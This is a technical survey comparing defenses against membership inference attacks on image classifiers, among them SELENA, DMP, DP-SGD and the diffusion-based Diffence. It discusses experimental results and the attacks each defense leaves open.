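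Contrary to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's advice to raise the temperature, Jagielski and colleagues found that lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% to about a quarter, with little change in accuracy. They attribute this to the low temperature pushing the smaller probabilities, which carry much of the information about members, toward zero. They suggest that DMP's results came from the loss of accuracy at very high temperatures, since a less accurate student also copies less of what its teacher memorized.

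This can't be the whole explanation, because increasing the temperature from 2 to 4 for the small DenseNet in the DMP paper narrowed the generalization gap and also raised test accuracy. The two papers also measured different things, and a model with a smaller gap can still leak more about a few unusual records. An owner who cares about the most exposed people has more reason to follow Jagielski and colleagues' result.

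They also found that distillation does little to protect the records the student trains on. This undermines the DMP paper's conclusion that its reference data face no membership inference risk. However, they left attacks on more complicated systems, such as SELENA, to later work.

### Auditing the most exposed records

Aerni and colleagues attacked SELENA as one of five empirical defenses in a study of how researchers test such methods. They first trained 20,000 undefended models on random halves of CIFAR-10's training images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the LiRA attack identified about 4% of members overall, but it detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the training runs that included that image.

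Training thousands of models for every defense would take too much computation, so Aerni and colleagues used 500 "canaries", records designed to be about as vulnerable to membership inference as the most vulnerable real ones. A common choice was an image with a random wrong label, because a model will usually predict that label with confidence only if it has memorized the image. They trained 64 models per defense, with each canary in the training data of half the models and the other 49,500 images in the training data of all of them. They then attacked each model, using the other 63 as shadow models.

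Different defenses have to be tested with different canaries and attacks. HAMP, for example, hides the model's confidence by randomizing its probabilities, so Aerni and colleagues attacked it with a label-only method.

The attack on SELENA used the weakness that Tang and colleagues had described. Suppose one photograph of a cat is mislabeled "truck" and a near-duplicate is labeled correctly. To label the near-duplicate, SELENA uses the 10 teachers that trained without it. Some of these trained on the mislabeled photograph, so they tend to predict "truck". The student learns this prediction, which reveals that the mislabeled photograph was in the training data.

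Mislabeled images alone gave a TPR of 13.8% at an FPR of 0.1%, about twice the figure for ordinary images. Adding a correctly labeled copy as a possible second member raised the TPR to 52.7%, which is close to the maximum because each copy was in the training data only half of the time. A direct test of Split-AI confirmed the mechanism. Querying a mislabeled image revealed nothing about its membership, as Tang and colleagues' theorem predicts, but querying its nearest neighbor revealed information about the mislabeled image's membership.

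Pairs like these occur naturally. Aerni and colleagues found a bird in CIFAR-10 that closely resembles another bird labeled "airplane". They also reached a TPR of 99.7% by adding a second copy of each canary, with the same wrong label, to every training set. This setup is less realistic because they found no natural pair in which both images were mislabeled.

### DP-SGD tuned for accuracy

Aerni and colleagues then tuned DP-SGD in the same way as the other defenses, for the best privacy at a test accuracy of at least 88%. They added techniques missing from the original algorithm, such as training on several altered copies of each image and averaging the model's parameters over time. They also let ε grow far beyond any useful value, to about 3,558 in the most private version and 180 million in a more accurate one.

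The other defenses in the comparison were RelaxLoss, which stops the training loss from falling too low; two versions of self-supervised learning, which learns most of its features without labels; and data-free distillation, which trains a student on synthetic images. The TPRs below are at an FPR of 0.1%:

| Method | Test accuracy | TPR, ordinary images | TPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
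| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,558 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 billion | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

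At about 88% test accuracy, DP-SGD leaked roughly a tenth as much about the canaries as HAMP, the best of the other defenses. DP-SGD works far better than its guarantee, probably in part because the guarantee also covers attackers who see every step of training, while these attackers saw only the final model.

SELENA's disadvantage depends heavily on the canaries. Aerni and colleagues attacked DP-SGD with mislabeled images, images from another dataset and uniform images, but not with the duplicate pairs they built for SELENA. On mislabeled images alone, SELENA's TPR of 13.8% is not far above DP-SGD's worst result of 9.5% at 91.1% test accuracy, and SELENA was 1.8 points more accurate. The choice would be much closer than the table suggests for an owner who could be sure that the data contained no mislabeled near-duplicates, but few owners of large datasets could be.

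The study did not test DMP. The closest method it tested was data-free distillation, whose student never trains on a real image. This method had the lowest TPR on ordinary images of any method except the most private DP-SGD, but its TPR on canaries was the second-highest among the empirical defenses. DMP's original evaluation reported only averages over records, so it could have missed a failure of this kind.

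The results also weaken the DMP paper's case against DP-SGD. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr stopped at ε = 198.5, where DP-SGD lost 15.3 points of test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues' most private version lost only 5.8 points, but they used a better network and about twice as much training data, so tuning doesn't account for the whole difference.

*Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) adopts their conclusion that a well-tuned DP-SGD is the stronger defense. But the evidence comes from CIFAR-10 alone, so it doesn't show that DP-SGD would do as well on the Texas hospital records, where Tang and colleagues' stricter version lost 13.2 points.

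Even on CIFAR-10, DP-SGD loses its advantage at the highest accuracies. When Aerni and colleagues trained it to 91.8% accuracy, its TPR on canaries rose to 63.2%, so SELENA was more accurate and leaked less. They suspect that no method can avoid this trade-off without public data, because classifying rare images correctly may require memorizing similar ones from the training set. They consider both defenses unsuitable for critical applications at these levels of leakage.

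## Diffence: regenerating inputs with a diffusion model, 2023 to 2026

DMP, SELENA and DP-SGD all require the owner to train a new model. In *DIFFENCE*, Peng, Naseh and Houmansadr (2023) proposed a defense that can be added to an image classifier already in use without changing the classifier. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, redraws each image a user submits with slightly different details, and the user receives the classifier's prediction for this reconstruction. The researchers presented a revised paper at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2025.

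A classifier tends to be overconfident on the exact images it trained on. Reconstructions of training images and of other images are both new to the classifier, so its confidence on the two should be more alike.

Researchers had already used this method against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. In diffusion purification, which Nie and colleagues described in 2022, a diffusion model adds noise to mask those changes and then removes the noise. Purification succeeds when it restores the correct prediction, whereas Diffence has to keep the predicted class, right or wrong, and change only the confidence.

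### How a query passes through Diffence

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It can generate a new image from pure noise, but Diffence starts it from a lightly noised copy of the user's image. If x₀ is the original, the copy after t steps of noise is

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × noise

The noise is Gaussian, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 toward 0 as t grows. Peng and colleagues' 2023 version used 40 steps. On the standard 1,000-step schedule, the noised copy after 40 steps is about 0.99 × x₀ + 0.14 × noise, so the image is still easy to recognize.

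This much noise mainly destroys fine detail. Most of a photograph's signal comes from broad shapes and gradual changes in color, and fine textures are much weaker. Because the noise is equally strong at every scale, it obscures the textures first, and the diffusion model then fills in new ones.

For each query, Diffence does the following:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and note the predicted class.
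2. Make N reconstructions, each with fresh noise. The 2023 version made 50.
3. Run the classifier on every reconstruction and discard those with a different predicted class.
4. Select one of the remaining reconstructions and return the classifier's probabilities for it.

The classifier processes the original image in step 1, but the user never sees its confidence on that image. If at least one reconstruction keeps the top class predicted for the original image, the returned prediction has that class too, so test accuracy can't change.

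The selection in step 4 depends on what the defender knows. Peng and colleagues convert the classifier's highest probability p into a logit:

φ(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

This spreads out the probabilities near 1, where members and non-members often differ. A probability of 0.99 becomes 4.6, and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

A defender who has examples of both members and non-members searches for the range of logits in which the two groups' reconstructions have the most similar distributions. Diffence then picks a random reconstruction with a logit in that range, or the closest one if none falls inside. Generating more reconstructions until one falls in the range is inefficient, because if an image's first reconstructions fall outside it, later ones usually do too.

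If the defender has only member samples, the range runs from their lowest logit to their mean, since the less confident members overlap most with non-members. A defender with no membership information, such as a company protecting a model that someone else trained, picks at random from the reconstructions that keep the class.

### How much it reduces leakage

The published experiments cover five image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the SVHN house numbers, and two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace. Peng and colleagues tested six attacks on undefended classifiers and on classifiers with one of six other defenses, each with and without Diffence. The attacker knows some members and non-members and can train an attack using reconstructions from the same diffusion model.

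On an undefended ResNet18, a common image classifier, Peng and colleagues reduced average attack accuracy across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN from 77.7% to 65.4%. They report this drop of 12.3 percentage points as a 15.8% reduction, relative to the original 77.7%. Their other headline figures are also relative, including reductions of 9.3% for SELENA, 12.2% for RelaxLoss and 14.4% for HAMP.

The 2023 version, whose figures differ slightly, makes it possible to separate the effect of reconstruction from that of selection. The last three columns give attack accuracy, averaged over the same three datasets:

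| Other defense | Change in test accuracy (points) | Without Diffence | With Diffence, random selection | With Diffence, members and non-members known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.2% | 70.0% | 67.6% |
| HAMP | −0.3 | 76.7% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| RelaxLoss | +0.1 | 72.3% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| MemGuard | 0 | 68.5% | 65.8% | 64.6% |
| Adversarial regularization | −6.6 | 59.5% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
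| SELENA | −1.9 | 58.9% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| DP-SGD | −9.1 | 55.8% | 54.6% | 54.8% |

On the undefended model, random selection gives 7.2 of the 9.6 points of improvement, so most of the benefit comes from reconstruction itself. Diffence helps most on classifiers that leak the most membership information and adds little to DP-SGD. In the 2025 version, the rule for a defender who knows only members raised the attack AUC on DP-SGD from 56.6% to 58.4%.

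Peng and colleagues tested only HAMP's training method, so the table, in which HAMP looks almost useless, doesn't measure the full defense. They left out the step that randomizes the output probabilities because it makes those probabilities meaningless to users. They also checked Diffence's calibration, meaning whether a classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and found that Diffence, unlike that step, keeps the confidence scores useful.

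Diffence adds a modest delay, averaging 57 milliseconds per image in the 2025 version. In the 2023 version, each image took 221 to 245 milliseconds in total with 50 reconstructions, compared with about 25 without a defense and 586 to 732 with MemGuard.

Peng and colleagues also tried returning the average prediction over all reconstructions, which can change the predicted class. With a diffusion model trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, twice as many as the classifier had, averaging raised an undefended classifier's test accuracy from 81.4% to 83.2% and lowered attack accuracy from 73.0% to 66.2%. The gain in test accuracy probably comes partly from the extra images, which don't need labels.

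There is little evidence on how well Diffence protects the most exposed people. Peng and colleagues ran LiRA only on SVHN, because LiRA requires more than 100 shadow models. Diffence reduced the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% by an average of 52.8%, in relative terms, across the six other defenses. But the test used only 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows just two false alarms, and one unusual non-member could change the measured TPR considerably.

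### Comparison with DP-SGD

The 2025 results support combining Diffence with SELENA. Together, they had an attack accuracy of 55.2% and lost 2.1 points of test accuracy. DP-SGD alone had a slightly higher attack accuracy, 56.2%, and lost 9.1 points. Diffence alone lost no test accuracy, but its attack accuracy was 65.4%.

This version of DP-SGD had almost no formal privacy guarantee. Peng and colleagues set the noise multiplier σ to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 0.05 on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and 0.01 on the face photographs. One record can shift the sum of the gradients by up to 10 times the standard deviation of the noise at σ = 0.1, and by up to 100 times at σ = 0.01.

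Their default settings used batches of 128 from 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 passes through the data. A rough calculation puts the ε of DP-SGD with the same settings at least in the thousands. Zafar, Zhan and colleagues (2026) write in *Neighborhood Blending* that getting close to normal accuracy generally requires an ε so large that the privacy guarantee effectively disappears.

Aerni and colleagues' version of DP-SGD also lacked a meaningful privacy guarantee and still did well, so low noise doesn't make the comparison unfair to DP-SGD. But Aerni and colleagues tuned their version carefully, while Peng and colleagues list only a fixed clipping bound of 1.2 and one noise multiplier per dataset.

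Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lost 6.7 points of accuracy under DP-SGD, from 81.4% to 74.7%, compared with 5.8 points for Aerni and colleagues' most private version. The set-ups differ too much to show how much better tuning would have helped in Peng and colleagues' experiments, but their DP-SGD model could probably have been more accurate.

### Attacks that use only the predicted class

Keeping the predicted class protects test accuracy, but it also means Diffence can't reduce the accuracy of the gap attack, which guesses "member" whenever the classifier is right. The six attacks in the main experiments don't include the gap attack, so the reported attack accuracy can be lower than what this simple attack achieves.

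In the 2023 version, one undefended CIFAR-100 classifier, trained with settings from the RelaxLoss paper, correctly classified 65.7% of its training images and 33.0% of new ones. By the gap formula, the gap attack should be about 66.3% accurate with or without Diffence. Peng and colleagues reported that Diffence reduced the best attack's accuracy from 67.6% to 58.0%, but if the attacker also tries the gap attack, the reduction is only about one point.

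The corresponding RelaxLoss model had training and test accuracies of 52.7% and 35.7%, so the gap attack would be 58.5% accurate. Peng and colleagues originally reported that Diffence lowered attack accuracy on this model from 57.4% to 53.6%. In the 2025 version, they found no gain from adding Diffence to RelaxLoss under its original settings, as one would expect from the gap formula.

Label-only attacks can also use more than whether the prediction is correct. The boundary attack measures how much an image has to change before the predicted class changes, since members often withstand larger changes. Peng and colleagues tested it on ResNet18:

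| Defense | Boundary attack accuracy without Diffence | With Diffence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 69.3% |
| SELENA | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| DP-SGD | 56.5% | 57.1% |

They don't name the dataset, but it is probably CIFAR-10. The gap attack scored 58.5% on the undefended model, which implies a generalization gap of 17 points. That fits their CIFAR-10 classifier, which had 81.4% test accuracy. If the dataset is CIFAR-10, the best attack that used probabilities reached 73.0% without Diffence, and an attacker who switches to the boundary attack loses less than four points.

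These results also weaken the case for choosing SELENA with Diffence over DP-SGD. The boundary attack is 59.4% accurate against SELENA with Diffence, compared with 56.5% against DP-SGD alone. SELENA with Diffence still has higher test accuracy, so neither defense is better on both privacy and accuracy.

In 2023, Peng and colleagues left out label-only attacks, calling them "strictly weaker" than attacks that use the full probabilities. That may be true for an undefended classifier, but Diffence disguises the probabilities without changing the predicted class, so a label-only attack can become the stronger one. In 2025, they acknowledged that Diffence doesn't counter these attacks and recommended combining it with a defense that does. SELENA lowers the boundary attack's accuracy by about ten points, but Diffence contributes nothing to that reduction.

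They also play down the threat by citing *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), in which Chen and Pattabiraman introduced HAMP. In its results for the Purchase100 shopping records, the boundary attack had a TPR of 0.00% against every model. But the loss attack, a type that can be quite accurate on average, had a TPR of only 0.09% on the undefended model. An attack with a TPR near zero can't identify members with high confidence, but it can still guess correctly much more often than chance.

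Mislabeled training images could be a worse problem. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled "truck" in the training data, and the classifier has memorized it. Diffence will return "truck" because it preserves the classifier's prediction. A classifier with 81.4% test accuracy that hadn't trained on the photograph would make this mistake only about 2% of the time, if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. An attacker who knows the wrong label could therefore identify the photograph as a member quite reliably without using any probabilities. Aerni and colleagues used such images as canaries, but Peng and colleagues didn't test them.

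### The diffusion model and repeated queries

Peng and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who sees only the final probabilities. An attacker with white-box access could run the classifier directly and skip the reconstruction step, so Diffence is unsuitable for a model that ships inside an app. DMP and SELENA don't have this weakness, because their protection is in the released model.

The diffusion model could also leak membership information. By default, Peng and colleagues trained it on the same private images as the classifier, with no privacy protection. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, show that a diffusion model's leakage depends on how accurately it reconstructs an image, and their attack needs as few as two queries. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) describes an attack called ReDiffuse that submits an image repeatedly,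 averages the returned variations and compares the result with the original.

Diffence blocks these attacks as long as the reconstructions stay hidden, but some of the signal could still reach the user indirectly. If the diffusion model reproduces members more faithfully than non-members, the classifier may remain more confident on the members' reconstructions. The attacks that Peng and colleagues trained on reconstructions should detect some of this difference, though they weren't designed to.

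The best answer to this concern is a diffusion model trained without the private data. Peng and colleagues tried a public one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and report comparable protection on all three main datasets. This may not hold for medical scans, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. They acknowledge that some datasets would need a diffusion model trained or fine-tuned on private images, which brings back the risk of leakage. Their experiments cover only images, so Diffence remains untested on data such as the Texas hospital records.

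Diffence makes new random reconstructions for each query, so an attacker could submit the same image many times and average the answers. Peng and colleagues don't report such an attack. In *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, Forough and Haddadi (2025) discuss the same problem for DynaNoise, which adds random noise to a classifier's output that averaging could largely cancel. They suggest saving the first answer and returning it whenever someone repeats the query.

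Averaging would do less damage to Diffence, because it gives the classifier's typical prediction on reconstructions, not its prediction on the original image. Peng and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 gives some support for this. When Diffence itself returned the average, attack accuracy was 66.2%, well below the 73.0% without a defense.

But repeated queries could reveal more than the average of the answers. When the defender uses a range of logits, an image whose reconstructions are all above the range in confidence will keep producing answers above it, and such images are more likely to be members. Saving answers would keep exact repeats from revealing anything new, but an attacker might get around this by changing one pixel each time.

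### Independent checks and later defenses

The NDSS artifact committee, which checks whether researchers' code works and supports their results, gave Diffence all three badges (available, functional and reproduced), according to secartifacts, which publishes these evaluations. Reviewers received the trained models and attack code, with instructions to start with the undefended and SELENA models. Reproducing the results makes a simple error less likely, but it doesn't test Diffence against attacks that its designers left out.

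Later researchers have mostly proposed competing defenses. Forough and Haddadi compared DynaNoise with five earlier methods, including SELENA and HAMP, but not Diffence. Zafar and colleagues proposed Neighborhood Blending, which replaces the classifier's probabilities for an image or record with the average of its probabilities for several similar training records in the same predicted class. They compared it mainly with MemGuard, adversarial regularization and DP-SGD.

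Neighborhood Blending also keeps the predicted class, so it can't stop the gap attack either. On the Texas hospital records, Zafar and colleagues report an attack accuracy of 49.4%, compared with 74.2% for MemGuard. The MemGuard figure comes from Song and Mittal, whose gap attack alone reached 74.2% accuracy on their model. Zafar and colleagues list attacks based on confidence and entropy but not the gap attack, so their comparison has the same weakness as Diffence's main results.
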